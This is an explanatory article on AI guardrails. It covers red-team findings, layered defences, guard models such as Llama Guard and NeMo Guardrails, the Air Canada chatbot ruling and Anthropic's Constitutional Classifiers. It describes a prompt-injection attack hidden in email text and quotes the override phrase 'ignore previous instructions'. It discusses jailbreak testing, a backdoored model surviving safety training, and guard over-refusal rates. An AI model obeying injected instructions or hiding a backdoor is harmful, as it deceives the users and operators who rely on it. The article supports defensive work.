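# AI guardrails: standing limits on what a system may say or do, and how red-team findings shape them

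## What a guardrail is and how it differs from a fix

A guardrail is a check or limit on what an AI system may take in, do or release. It is separate from the model's own judgement and stays in force while the system runs. A filter that keeps a chatbot from printing a customer's account number is a guardrail. So is a rule that an AI agent (a model that can operate other software by itself) may not delete a database without a person's approval. Guardrails range from a simple list of forbidden words to a guard model, a second language model that checks the first one's inputs and outputs.

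SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, a practice page from Software Engineering for Machine Learning, says the purpose of guardrails is to limit the "blast radius" of failures, meaning how much damage a failure can do. Programmers can often rule out a bad result in ordinary software before they release it, but they mostly cannot with a machine-learning model, because models are probabilistic. The page therefore argues that the limit has to hold at run time, "independently of what the model predicts". For example, a model that has learned to refuse requests for malware may still comply when someone words the request differently, but a guardrail should hold whether or not the model refuses.

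Some writers use the word more broadly. At IBM, Krantz and Jonker (2025), in *What are AI guardrails?*, count policies, technical controls and monitoring as guardrails, and their list includes cleaning the training data and fine-tuning the model itself. That is a reasonable way to list everything a company does about safety, but it blurs the difference between changing a model and putting a limit around an unchanged one. The narrower sense keeps the two separate, which makes it easier to ask what is still wrong with the model behind the limit.

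### Red teaming and what a finding contains

Red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave before others do, is one way to learn where the system needs a guardrail. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War exercises, the red team played the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the method to computer security. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

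Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018, and by October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team breaks each finding down into the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the steps that reproduce the attack, the weakness that makes it possible and the impact. In the paper's example, an assistant summarises a user's email, and a scammer sends a message with hidden text instructing it to put a malicious link in its summary. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the material they read, and the impact depends on what the link does when the user clicks it. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

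A red-team finding is rarely a yes or no, because the same prompt can fail nine times and work on the tenth. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a community that publishes security advice, tells testers to run each attack several times and report how often it succeeds. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get through. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that this rate describes a single session and may differ if the test is repeated. The OWASP guide also tells testers to attack through the same route that users take, with the production filters switched on. Testing the bare model is useful for showing what the model will do, but it doesn't show whether the harm would have reached anyone.

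### Retrain, remove or contain

Suppose the red team has shown that the email attack works. The developer can retrain the model on similar messages until it ignores the hidden text, which is the only option here that tries to fix the weakness itself. The developer can also bar the assistant from reading mail from outside the company, which blocks the attack but leaves the weakness in place and makes the product less useful. Or the developer can leave the model unchanged and add a guardrail that removes links to unapproved sites from every summary. The model still falls for the trick, but the user no longer sees the resulting link.

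Developers often settle for containment even though retraining looks like the proper answer, partly because containment is faster and partly because some of them lack access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, describes engineers under heavy time pressure who deploy a general-purpose model and put filters around it, since they can update a filter without retraining anything and can use one set of filters for many products. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a company renting a model over the internet controls the prompt, the material it sends along and the guardrails around the call. Such a company cannot retrain the model because it has no control over the weights.

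Retraining a model against a known attack does not show that it will resist similar ones. The model may have learned the general lesson or only the examples the red team found. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger in the prompt that sets off bad behaviour. The standard safety methods, including adversarial training (training on attacks that testers have found), did not eliminate the backdoor, even in combination. A deliberately planted backdoor is an extreme case, but the result is evidence against assuming that training against a weakness removes it.

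Prompt injection may have no fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database treats commands and data differently, and a properly built query keeps the two separate. A language model has no such boundary, since it receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

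The same article warns that not every guardrail works. A filter that looks for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" fails for much the same reason as retraining, since there are endless ways to word the same instruction. David C prefers fixed, non-AI safeguards that constrain what the system can do. The check on links is one such safeguard, because it only has to compare each link with the list of sites and does not need to recognise the attack.

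Whichever response a developer chooses, someone has to test the system again. Majumdar and colleagues ask organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk and verify that the remedy has not introduced new problems. They argue that red teaming without these steps is only a performance. Retesting is especially important for a guardrail, because the underlying weakness remains.

### Content, decision and output

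Guardrails can be sorted into levels by what they limit. Content guardrails limit subject matter. Decision guardrails limit what the system may decide or do by itself, such as calling a tool or spending money. Output guardrails can block, redact, correct or replace the finished response before it reaches a person or another program. SE-ML instead sorts guardrails into input, output and operational types, which correspond only roughly to these levels.

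| Level | Example | Where it falls in SE-ML's division |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A classifier turns away a request for working malware | Input guardrails; also output guardrails that enforce a rule on prohibited content |
| Decision | A rule stops an agent's command to delete a production database | Output guardrails that check a result before the system acts on it; operational guardrails such as caps on retries and time |
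| Output | A filter replaces an account number in a reply with a notice | Output guardrails |

SE-ML also lists governance guardrails. These amount to writing down, at design time, which limits the system must stay within and turning each into something engineers can test. This work produces run-time limits but is not itself a run-time limit.

Limits on an agent's actions are hard to classify. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, counts an agent's calls to other software as output because they leave the agent just as a reply does. This puts a rude sentence and a deleted database in the same category. *AgentTrust* (2026) shows what goes wrong when the same kind of check handles both. Llama Guard, a widely used guard model, judges a command to erase a whole disk partly by the text around it, when what matters is that nobody can undo the command. *Bounded Autonomy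 for Enterprise AI* (2026) places content guardrails between the model and the user, and limits on action between what the model proposes and what the company's systems carry out. An agent's safety also depends on the whole sequence of its actions, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues, and a check that reads one reply at a time can't assess that sequence.

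Other divisions are in use. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) follows a request through admission, routing, evidence and release. Routing sorts requests by intent, and evidence covers the material the system looks up. Admission corresponds fairly well to the content level and release to the output level. There is no single correct scheme, but sorting by content, decision and output has the advantage of showing what is at stake when a guardrail fails.

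### False positives and false negatives

A guardrail can err by letting through a harmful request or response (a false negative) or by blocking a harmless one (a false positive). Many guardrails are classifiers, models that give each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold score at which blocking begins. Krantz and Jonker note that a lower threshold catches more harmful material but also flags more safe material. Better classifiers reduce this trade-off, but *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that no general guardrail can be free of error.

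A guardrail's false positives can far outnumber the attacks it stops. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are attacks, and its guardrail misses 10% of attacks and wrongly blocks 10% of harmless requests. It blocks 9 attacks and 999 harmless requests. More than 99% of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless, even though it could fairly be described as 90% accurate. This proportion rises as attacks become rarer.

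A check's miss rate depends on whether sending an action to a human for review counts as stopping it. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran several checks on 1,119 sample actions by AI agents, 560 of which were labeled "block". One of the checks was a language model that often sent actions to a human for review instead of allowing or blocking them. It missed 1.4% of the actions it should have stopped if a review counts as a catch, and 9.8% if a review counts as a miss. Which figure is right depends on whether a person actually reviews those actions, and a buyer can't learn that from the miss rate alone.

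### The arithmetic of layers

Since every check lets something through, developers use several together. Engineers call this defence in depth and usually picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese, in which harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it with combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone. How much each added check helps depends on how much it catches that the others miss.

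Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If the checks share a weakness and miss exactly the same attacks, the probability is 10%, and two of the three add no protection. Dung and Mai extend the example to ten layers, which all fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The correlated layers fail ten times as often as a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate.

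Independence between checks helps catch attacks, which must get past every check, but it also increases false positives, because a single mistaken check is enough to block a harmless request. If five checks each wrongly block 10% of harmless traffic, and their errors are again independent, together they block 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of it. If all five made the same mistakes, they would block only 10%.

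Real stacks lie somewhere between the extremes. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a design for layered safeguards, gives a bound for the case where checks are independent most of the time but some common cause can blind them all at once. With γ (gamma) for the probability of the common cause and ε₁ to εₙ for the miss rates of the n checks the rest of the time:

P(all miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ)

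If 1% of attacks arrive in a language that none of the three earlier checks can process, the bound is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, eleven times the figure for full independence. Using ten checks instead of three lowers it only to 1.0%, because the bound can't fall below γ however many layers are added. Ten independent checks that each wrongly block 10% of harmless traffic would together block 65% of it. Past a certain point, adding another layer of the same sort stops almost no additional attacks but blocks much more harmless traffic.

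Yang measured whether guardrail layers fail independently and found that it depends on what the layers are made of. Two language models acting as judges of an agent's actions each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have stopped. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. Yang also paired one of the judges with a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% on their own. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Using a judge from a different company did little to restore independence. This result fits poorly with the common advice to mix vendors, which Eslamimehr also gives, and suggests that a different mechanism matters more than a different supplier.

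Layers need low miss rates as well as independence. On a set of cloud-computing actions that its rules were not written for, the rule layer missed 53%, and a layer like that lets through about half of what its partner misses, however independent it is. Improving a layer also does not always improve the stack. An extra pack of rules lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (with reviews counted as misses) but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. A large caveat to all of these numbers, which Yang states plainly, is that no attacker was adapting to the checks. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, so multiplying miss rates from a fixed test set is a poor guide to how the stack would perform against an attacker looking for actions that every layer misses.

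A layer also has to be able to detect the attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates this with an insurance company's assistant, using made-up but plausible rates. When a user types a malicious instruction directly, the model, an input filter and an output filter together cut the attacker's success to 6%. When the instruction is inside a document that the assistant looks up, 42% of attacks still succeed, and the input filter hardly helps because it checks the user's question, not the document. When someone asks for a file they have no right to read, all three layers are useless and only access control on the documents works. The two filters also block 4.9% of legitimate requests. The example shows why counting layers is of little use without knowing which attacks each one can detect.

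### Failures without an attacker

Red teaming gives a guardrail designer a list of attacks, which may be the wrong list to work from. Burt and colleagues object that red teaming concentrates on people who are trying to break a system and so misses most of the risks in typical use, which accounts for nearly all the traffic. Without anyone attacking it, a chatbot can give plausible but wrong medical advice or treat one group of applicants worse than another, and do so without using any word that a filter would catch. Burt and colleagues work for a company that sells AI governance services and have an interest in the conclusion, but the examples are good.

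The objection applies more to common practice than to the method. Microsoft's testers also imitate ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scheme for describing findings does not assume hostile intent. *Reality Check* (2025) describes exercises that bring in members of the public to widen the range of risks tested. But Majumdar and colleagues find that most AI red teaming focuses narrowly on flaws in the model and neglects the people and systems around it, which is close to the critics' view. Even a broad exercise eventually ends, while the users, the attackers and often the model keep changing.

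Monitoring covers the time after that date. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and calls to other software, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed calls can reveal them early. SE-ML recommends that engineers treat every guardrail violation in production as an incident and look for its cause, so that live use produces findings much as a red team does. For failures without an attacker, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests running a fixed set of tests against the live system on a schedule. These tests can reveal that a supplier has quietly updated the model, or that answers in one language have got worse, even when the ordinary dashboards show nothing unusual.

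Monitoring finds a harm after it has begun, so it cannot replace a limit on irreversible harms. It also creates a privacy risk, because a full log of what people ask a chatbot is a new store of personal data. The textbook's compromise is to keep the structure of every exchange, but its content only where someone has relied on the answer or a guardrail has been triggered.

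## Rules and guard models around a business chatbot

A customer-service chatbot's answer can pass any filter for harmful content and still cost someone money. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns such an answer. On the day in November 2022 that Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for travel after a death in the immediate family. The bot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy excluded claims made after travel. The bot's reply had included a link to the web page with the correct rule.

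Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the bot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the bot was part of the website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page, but Rivers answered that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. Finally, the airline relied on the terms of its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. According to a commentary in Business Law Today, the ruling is not a court decision but is a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI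 tools.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The wrong sentence may have come from a language model or from a script an employee wrote, and if it was a script, correcting the text would matter more than adding a guardrail. In either case, the correct rule was one click away on the airline's own page, so a check that compared the reply with that page could have caught the mistake.

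### Checking the question

The following steps use a hypothetical airline's guarded assistant, built on a language model, rather than Air Canada's system. A customer writes that her grandmother has died and that she has already flown to the funeral, and asks whether she can get a partial refund. Under a policy like Air Canada's, the assistant should tell her that she can't.

A guard model checks the user's question before the main model receives it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that many later guard models follow. The researchers, at Meta, trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to classify text using six risk categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The guard's prompt includes a plain-language description of what is unacceptable in each category,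 so a developer can add or drop categories by editing the prompt. To teach the model to follow the list in its prompt, the researchers took some harmful training examples, deleted every category that the text violated, and changed the label to "safe".

Meta's in-house red team labeled 13,997 prompts and responses, including 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related requests cover a narrower field.

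Llama Guard classifies user messages and assistant replies as separate tasks. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is a safe question, but the assistant gives an unsafe reply by suggesting stealing one from a zoo. The guard's output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and if the word is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. This short format is easy for software to act on. Developers can also use the probability the model assigns to the first word as a score and set a threshold for blocking.

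Llama Guard should classify the customer's question as "safe", since none of the six categories covers refunds. It would also pass a wrong answer about refunds for the same reason, so it would not have helped Moffatt.

### Keeping to the subject

The airline also has to keep the assistant from discussing some harmless subjects, such as an election or the customer's grandmother's will. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA, gave developers an early way to write such limits themselves. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) describe it in *NeMo Guardrails* as a proxy between the user and the language model. They distinguish topical rails, which steer the conversation, from execution rails, which run code, for example to check a message or call another program.

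Developers write the rails in Colang, a language that mixes English and Python. For a topical rail, the developer writes several sample messages, such as "Can I claim a bereavement fare after my trip?", and gives them a short label for their meaning, such as "ask about bereavement refund". The developer then writes a flow, which sets out what happens when a message has that label. In this example, the assistant might look up the fare rules and answer from them. With a flow for questions about politics, it would politely refuse.

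The toolkit finds the stored samples that most resemble the customer's message and puts them into a prompt, and the language model writes a label for the new message. If the label matches a flow, the flow determines the next step. Otherwise the model chooses it. The model then writes the reply. These model calls must run one after another, and Rebedea and colleagues estimate that they make a reply take about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an unguarded one.

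The developer's rule is fixed, but a language model decides whether it applies. If the model labels the customer's message as a question about baggage, the bereavement rule never runs. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) likewise links NeMo's effectiveness to its search for similar samples. Rebedea and colleagues found that each label needs at least three samples to work well, and that some models' labels vary so much that the toolkit should accept a near match.

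The toolkit's execution rails include two checks for harm, one on the user's message and one on the reply. Each puts a yes-or-no question to a language model. With both checks on, GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked close to 99% of harmful requests, up from 93% without them, and wrongly blocked 2% of helpful ones. Rebedea and colleagues still advise against using the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

### Looking up the rule and issuing the refund

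The assistant next searches the airline's documents for the bereavement policy. A guardrail limits the search to current, approved pages and records that this customer has a right to see. Retrieved text can also carry prompt injection, which is a larger problem for agents. For the refund question, the main danger is an outdated page, because later checks compare the answer with whatever the search found, so a wrong answer that agrees with an old page will look well supported.

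The customer may also ask the assistant to pay the refund. A sensible design lets the language model fill in a request but leaves the decision to ordinary software. That software checks the booking record to see whether the trip has taken place, compares the amount with a cap and sends unusual cases to an employee. The customer can talk the model into requesting a refund, but this doesn't change the booking record. In NeMo Guardrails, a developer could write this as an execution rail. This rail would protect the airline's money but would not have protected Moffatt, who lost money by relying on the bot's false promise.

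### Checking the answer

Suppose the assistant's draft repeats the mistake from the Moffatt case and tells the customer they have 90 days to apply. The draft is polite, harmless and on topic, so the airline needs a factual check to stop it.

NeMo's fact-checking rail prompts a language model to judge whether the retrieved page supports the draft answer. Rebedea and colleagues tested this on a set in which half the answers were correct and another model had subtly falsified the rest. The rail's accuracy was about 80%, which is too low for an airline to rely on it alone.

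A second rail covers questions when there is no document to consult. It has the model answer the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree, on the theory that made-up facts vary between attempts. On 20 questions with a false premise, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined to answer or flagged a possible error in 65% of cases without the rail, and in up to 95% with it. The test was very small, and the rail would miss errors that the model repeats consistently. For example, a model that has learned an old fare rule may give it every time.

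Fare rules are precise enough to check with formal logic, and Amazon sells a service for this kind of checking called Automated Reasoning checks. A company uploads its policy, and software turns it into variables and logical rules that the company's staff can correct. One rule might be that a customer who has completed the trip is not eligible for a bereavement fare. If the assistant drafts an answer telling such a customer that they are eligible, a language model translates the exchange into the same variables, marking both "trip completed" and "eligible" as true. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, then finds the contradiction with the rule. Amazon claims up to 99% verification accuracy, which is a best-case figure from the vendor itself. The solver's logic is exact, but the translation still depends on a language model, and if that model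 misreads the draft, the solver will check the wrong statement.

Other output checks test format rather than truth. If the assistant fills in a refund request, the airline's software may need a booking number, an amount and a reason code in fixed fields. A short program can reject a request that lacks a field or has words where the amount belongs, and have the model try again. This check is reliable and takes little computation, but a correctly formatted request for the wrong amount passes it.

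A privacy filter removes personal data before the reply goes out. Card numbers and email addresses have a regular shape that a text pattern can match, while names usually need a trained model. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, cites OneShield, a privacy guardrail for 26 languages with an F1 score of 0.95 at detecting sensitive items. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are sensitive with the share of sensitive items that the filter finds, and a perfect score is 1. The filter must also identify whose data it has found, because a customer needs her own booking number in the reply but should never see anyone else's.

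### Guard models that read a written policy

Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails appeared in 2023. Meta has since released Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, as well as Llama Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injection. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes these models. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard handles many languages. NVIDIA's original NeMo Guardrails toolkit prompted a general-purpose model, but the company now offers a trained guard model, Nemotron-Safety. *RealGuard* (2026) distinguishes guards that give a label directly, as Llama Guard does, from those that write out their reasoning first.

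OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which developers can download and run themselves, takes a safety policy along with the text to be checked, reasons about both and gives a decision. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with the traditional classifier, which is not given the policy and infers it from thousands of labeled examples. When a red team finds a gap, the company can therefore edit the policy instead of collecting examples and retraining the model. Llama Guard also reads category descriptions in its prompt, so the difference is partly one of degree, but it was trained on one fixed taxonomy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to write such a policy, and its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces ready-made ones. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a more limited flexibility, in which each request specifies which categories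 to check, including data leaks, and how sensitive the check should be.

In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard classified a text correctly under every one of several policies only 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In its own products, it runs small, fast classifiers first and uses the reasoning model on what they flag. Developers can read the model's reasoning for a decision, but OpenAI warns that it may include content that does not reflect the policy.

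Zhang, He and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne tested this kind of guard on more complicated policies in *SafePyramid* (2026). They wrote three policies of increasing difficulty for each of 1,000 conversations and asked each model to list exactly which rules the conversation broke. The easiest policies have about 16 separate rules. The next level adds exceptions, which waive a rule, and conditions, which make a rule stricter. In an airline's policy, an exception might allow refunds after travel if the airline cancelled the return flight, and a condition might require a death certificate for bereavement claims. The hardest level rewrites the rules in terms of invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it learned in training.

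| Share of conversations with every broken rule correctly listed | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

Requiring an exact list is a harsh standard, since a chatbot often only needs to know whether a reply breaks any rule. Language models also wrote the conversations and policies, and human experts checked only a sample. But the scoring is unlikely to explain a fall from 38.6% to 2.0% on the same conversations. Zhang and colleagues also had the guard judge one rule at a time, with the relevant context already arranged for it, and its score at the middle level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. This suggests that the guard's main weakness is in working out how the rules affect one another. A developer can do that work in advance,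 but the guard then needs a separate call for every rule. For something as definite as a fare policy, it makes more sense to put the rules in ordinary code or formal logic and keep the policy-reading guard for matters of judgement, such as whether a message is harassment.

### How often guard models are wrong

Young, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten public guard models on harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on prompts from public collections but 33.8% on new ones written for the study. The gap between public and new prompts was only 6.5 points for one of IBM's Granite Guardian models. Young suggests that some guards had seen the public prompts in training, which would make their published scores misleading.

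The gap may overstate the problem because only 145 of the prompts were new and 135 of those were harmful, while the public ones included many harmless prompts that are easier to classify. The paper's counts by source also add up to 1,545, not the 1,445 it gives as the total. The result is still a good reason to test a guard on prompts that its developer could not have seen. Young also found that two of the guards sometimes responded to a harmful request by writing the harmful content instead of a label, a failure that an accuracy score doesn't show.

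The Llama Guard models in the same test passed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. They probably missed so many partly because most of the harmful prompts came from jailbreak collections, and Llama Guard's categories describe dangerous subjects, not attempts to get around a model's rules. Meta has a separate classifier for such attempts.

False-positive rates depend heavily on which harmless prompts the testers choose. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) used five ordinary datasets. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) combined everyday requests with prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that look harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, and *Exstill* (2026) used the thousand hardest questions in OR-Bench.

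| Harmless prompts | Share wrongly flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary datasets | Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard: under 1% | *SingProbe Technical Report* |
| Everyday requests and OR-Bench | Llama Guard: 1.83% | *HE-Guardrail* |
| Prompts with three suspicious words | Llama Guard 4: 2.65%; Qwen3Guard: 3.54%; Granite: 10.62% | *Safety Reconstructed* |
| Hardest OR-Bench questions | Qwen3Guard: 72.7% to 82.2%; gpt-oss-safeguard: 90.5% | *Exstill* |

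All four papers present their own guard, so the researchers have some interest in tests on which established guards do badly. The 90.5% figure should also be read with care because gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy. Testers have to supply one, as the *AprielGuard* team did, and a strict policy will produce more false positives whatever the model's quality. A low false positive rate can also be misleading. In *HE-Guardrail*, two other detection methods flagged almost no harmless prompts, but they also let more attacks through.

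Results also depend on whether the guard checks the prompt or the response. In *SelfGrader* (2026), Llama Guard wrongly flagged 5.40% of harmless prompts when it checked the prompt, and fewer when it checked the response, probably because alarming questions often get harmless answers. Checking only the response means generating a reply that the guard may then block, but that may be acceptable for the airline. Before choosing a threshold, the airline should run the guard on its own past questions, including those from customers writing about a death.

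## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to stop people from getting help from its Claude models with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is a narrower purpose than that of a general guard model such as Llama Guard. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In preliminary experiments, they trained a model on attacks that red-teamers had found, but what it learned did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code. They therefore put the limit in filters outside the model.

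Constitutional Classifiers mainly target the universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that works on the vast majority of forbidden requests in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that making a weapon takes many steps, and that an untrained person needs detailed, correct help with most of them and can't tell when an answer is wrong. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten is of little use to such a person. But an expert who lacks one piece of information may need only one successful answer, and a filter that stops every universal jailbreak could still let that answer through.

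### From a written list to a working filter

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the system should allow and forbid. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The published list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, making or spreading the most tightly controlled chemicals. The list of allowed content is much longer and includes school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of fireworks. It also includes requests that are harmful in other ways, such as how to make a fake ID, so that the classifier is trained to let them through and the model's own training handles them.

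The allowed list also helps catch attacks. When the researchers left out the training examples based on it, the classifiers caught far fewer jailbreaks at the same false positive rate. A classifier that can't tell a chemistry lesson from a weapons recipe has to let more recipes through to avoid blocking lessons.

Anthropic generates the training examples instead of collecting them. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests for every category on the list, then writes harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Anthropic then adds versions of the examples that are translated, reworded or recast in the style of known jailbreaks, along with harmless requests from contractors. If a new danger appears, the company can add a line to the list and generate a new training set, which is much quicker than having people write thousands of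 dangerous questions.

The researchers use these examples to train two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads everything the user has sent and blocks requests for forbidden content. It also blocks attempts to have Claude encode its answer, whatever the subject, because the output classifier sees only the answer and could not decode it.

The output classifier checks Claude's response as Claude writes it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the full response will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the response stops. For example, if the threshold is 0.7 and the estimates for three successive tokens are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.85, the response stops at the third token, even if the estimate would have fallen to 0.30 at the fourth.

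The training method has to reflect this. Each example has one label for the entire response, and the classifier learns to predict that label from every partial version of the text. If sₜ is its estimate after token t, the prediction that counts in training is:

pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At first each token's estimate counts separately, which keeps the learning stable. By the end only the highest estimate so far counts. This matches how the classifier works in deployment, where a single high estimate is enough to stop a response.

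A response may already contain something dangerous by the time the output classifier stops it. Sharma and colleagues checked for this by cutting off responses where the classifier would have stopped them and having a language model judge the text up to that point. Of 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, 117 (about 1.2%) had produced harmful information before the cutoff.

### The prototype and its human testers

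The best-known test of the classifiers used a prototype that was too strict for real use. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months they tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each report. Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" of red teaming is the low end of its estimate, which goes up to 7,417 hours and has a central value of 4,720. The estimate relies partly on hours that participants reported themselves and may be too high.

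A language model graded each answer by measuring how much key information it shared with answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, so the testers had not found a universal jailbreak. Nine reports passed on more than six questions. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

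These scores probably overstate what the participants obtained. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the high-scoring answers were long and general, and earned points without giving much practical help. One report that at first looked like a complete success depended on a software error. The output classifier correctly flagged the response, but the system still let through up to 128 more tokens.

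The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different set-ups. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and one with safety training to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier too reduced it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because participants had altered their questions so much to get past the filters that they were no longer asking for the forbidden information. Even so, the classifiers reduced harmful answers far more than the model's safety training did.

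Sharma and colleagues then used a simplified model to estimate what this means for someone trying to carry out a long scientific process. Every step has to succeed. With an unguarded model, the chance of success at each step is 95%. With the classifiers, an attacker as good as the best participant gets a fully detailed answer 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time the attacker gets a half-detailed one, which gives a 50% chance of success. The chance for each step is therefore:

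0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

If the chance of success at each step falls from 95% to 77%, the chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰). This assumes the attacker gets only one try at each step. Someone who notices a failure and asks again would do much better, and Sharma and colleagues present the model only as an illustration.

### The lighter version

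To make a version that Anthropic could deploy, the researchers based both classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. They also extended the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and narrowed the subject to chemical weapons. They tested this version on about 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, not with a human red team. The classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

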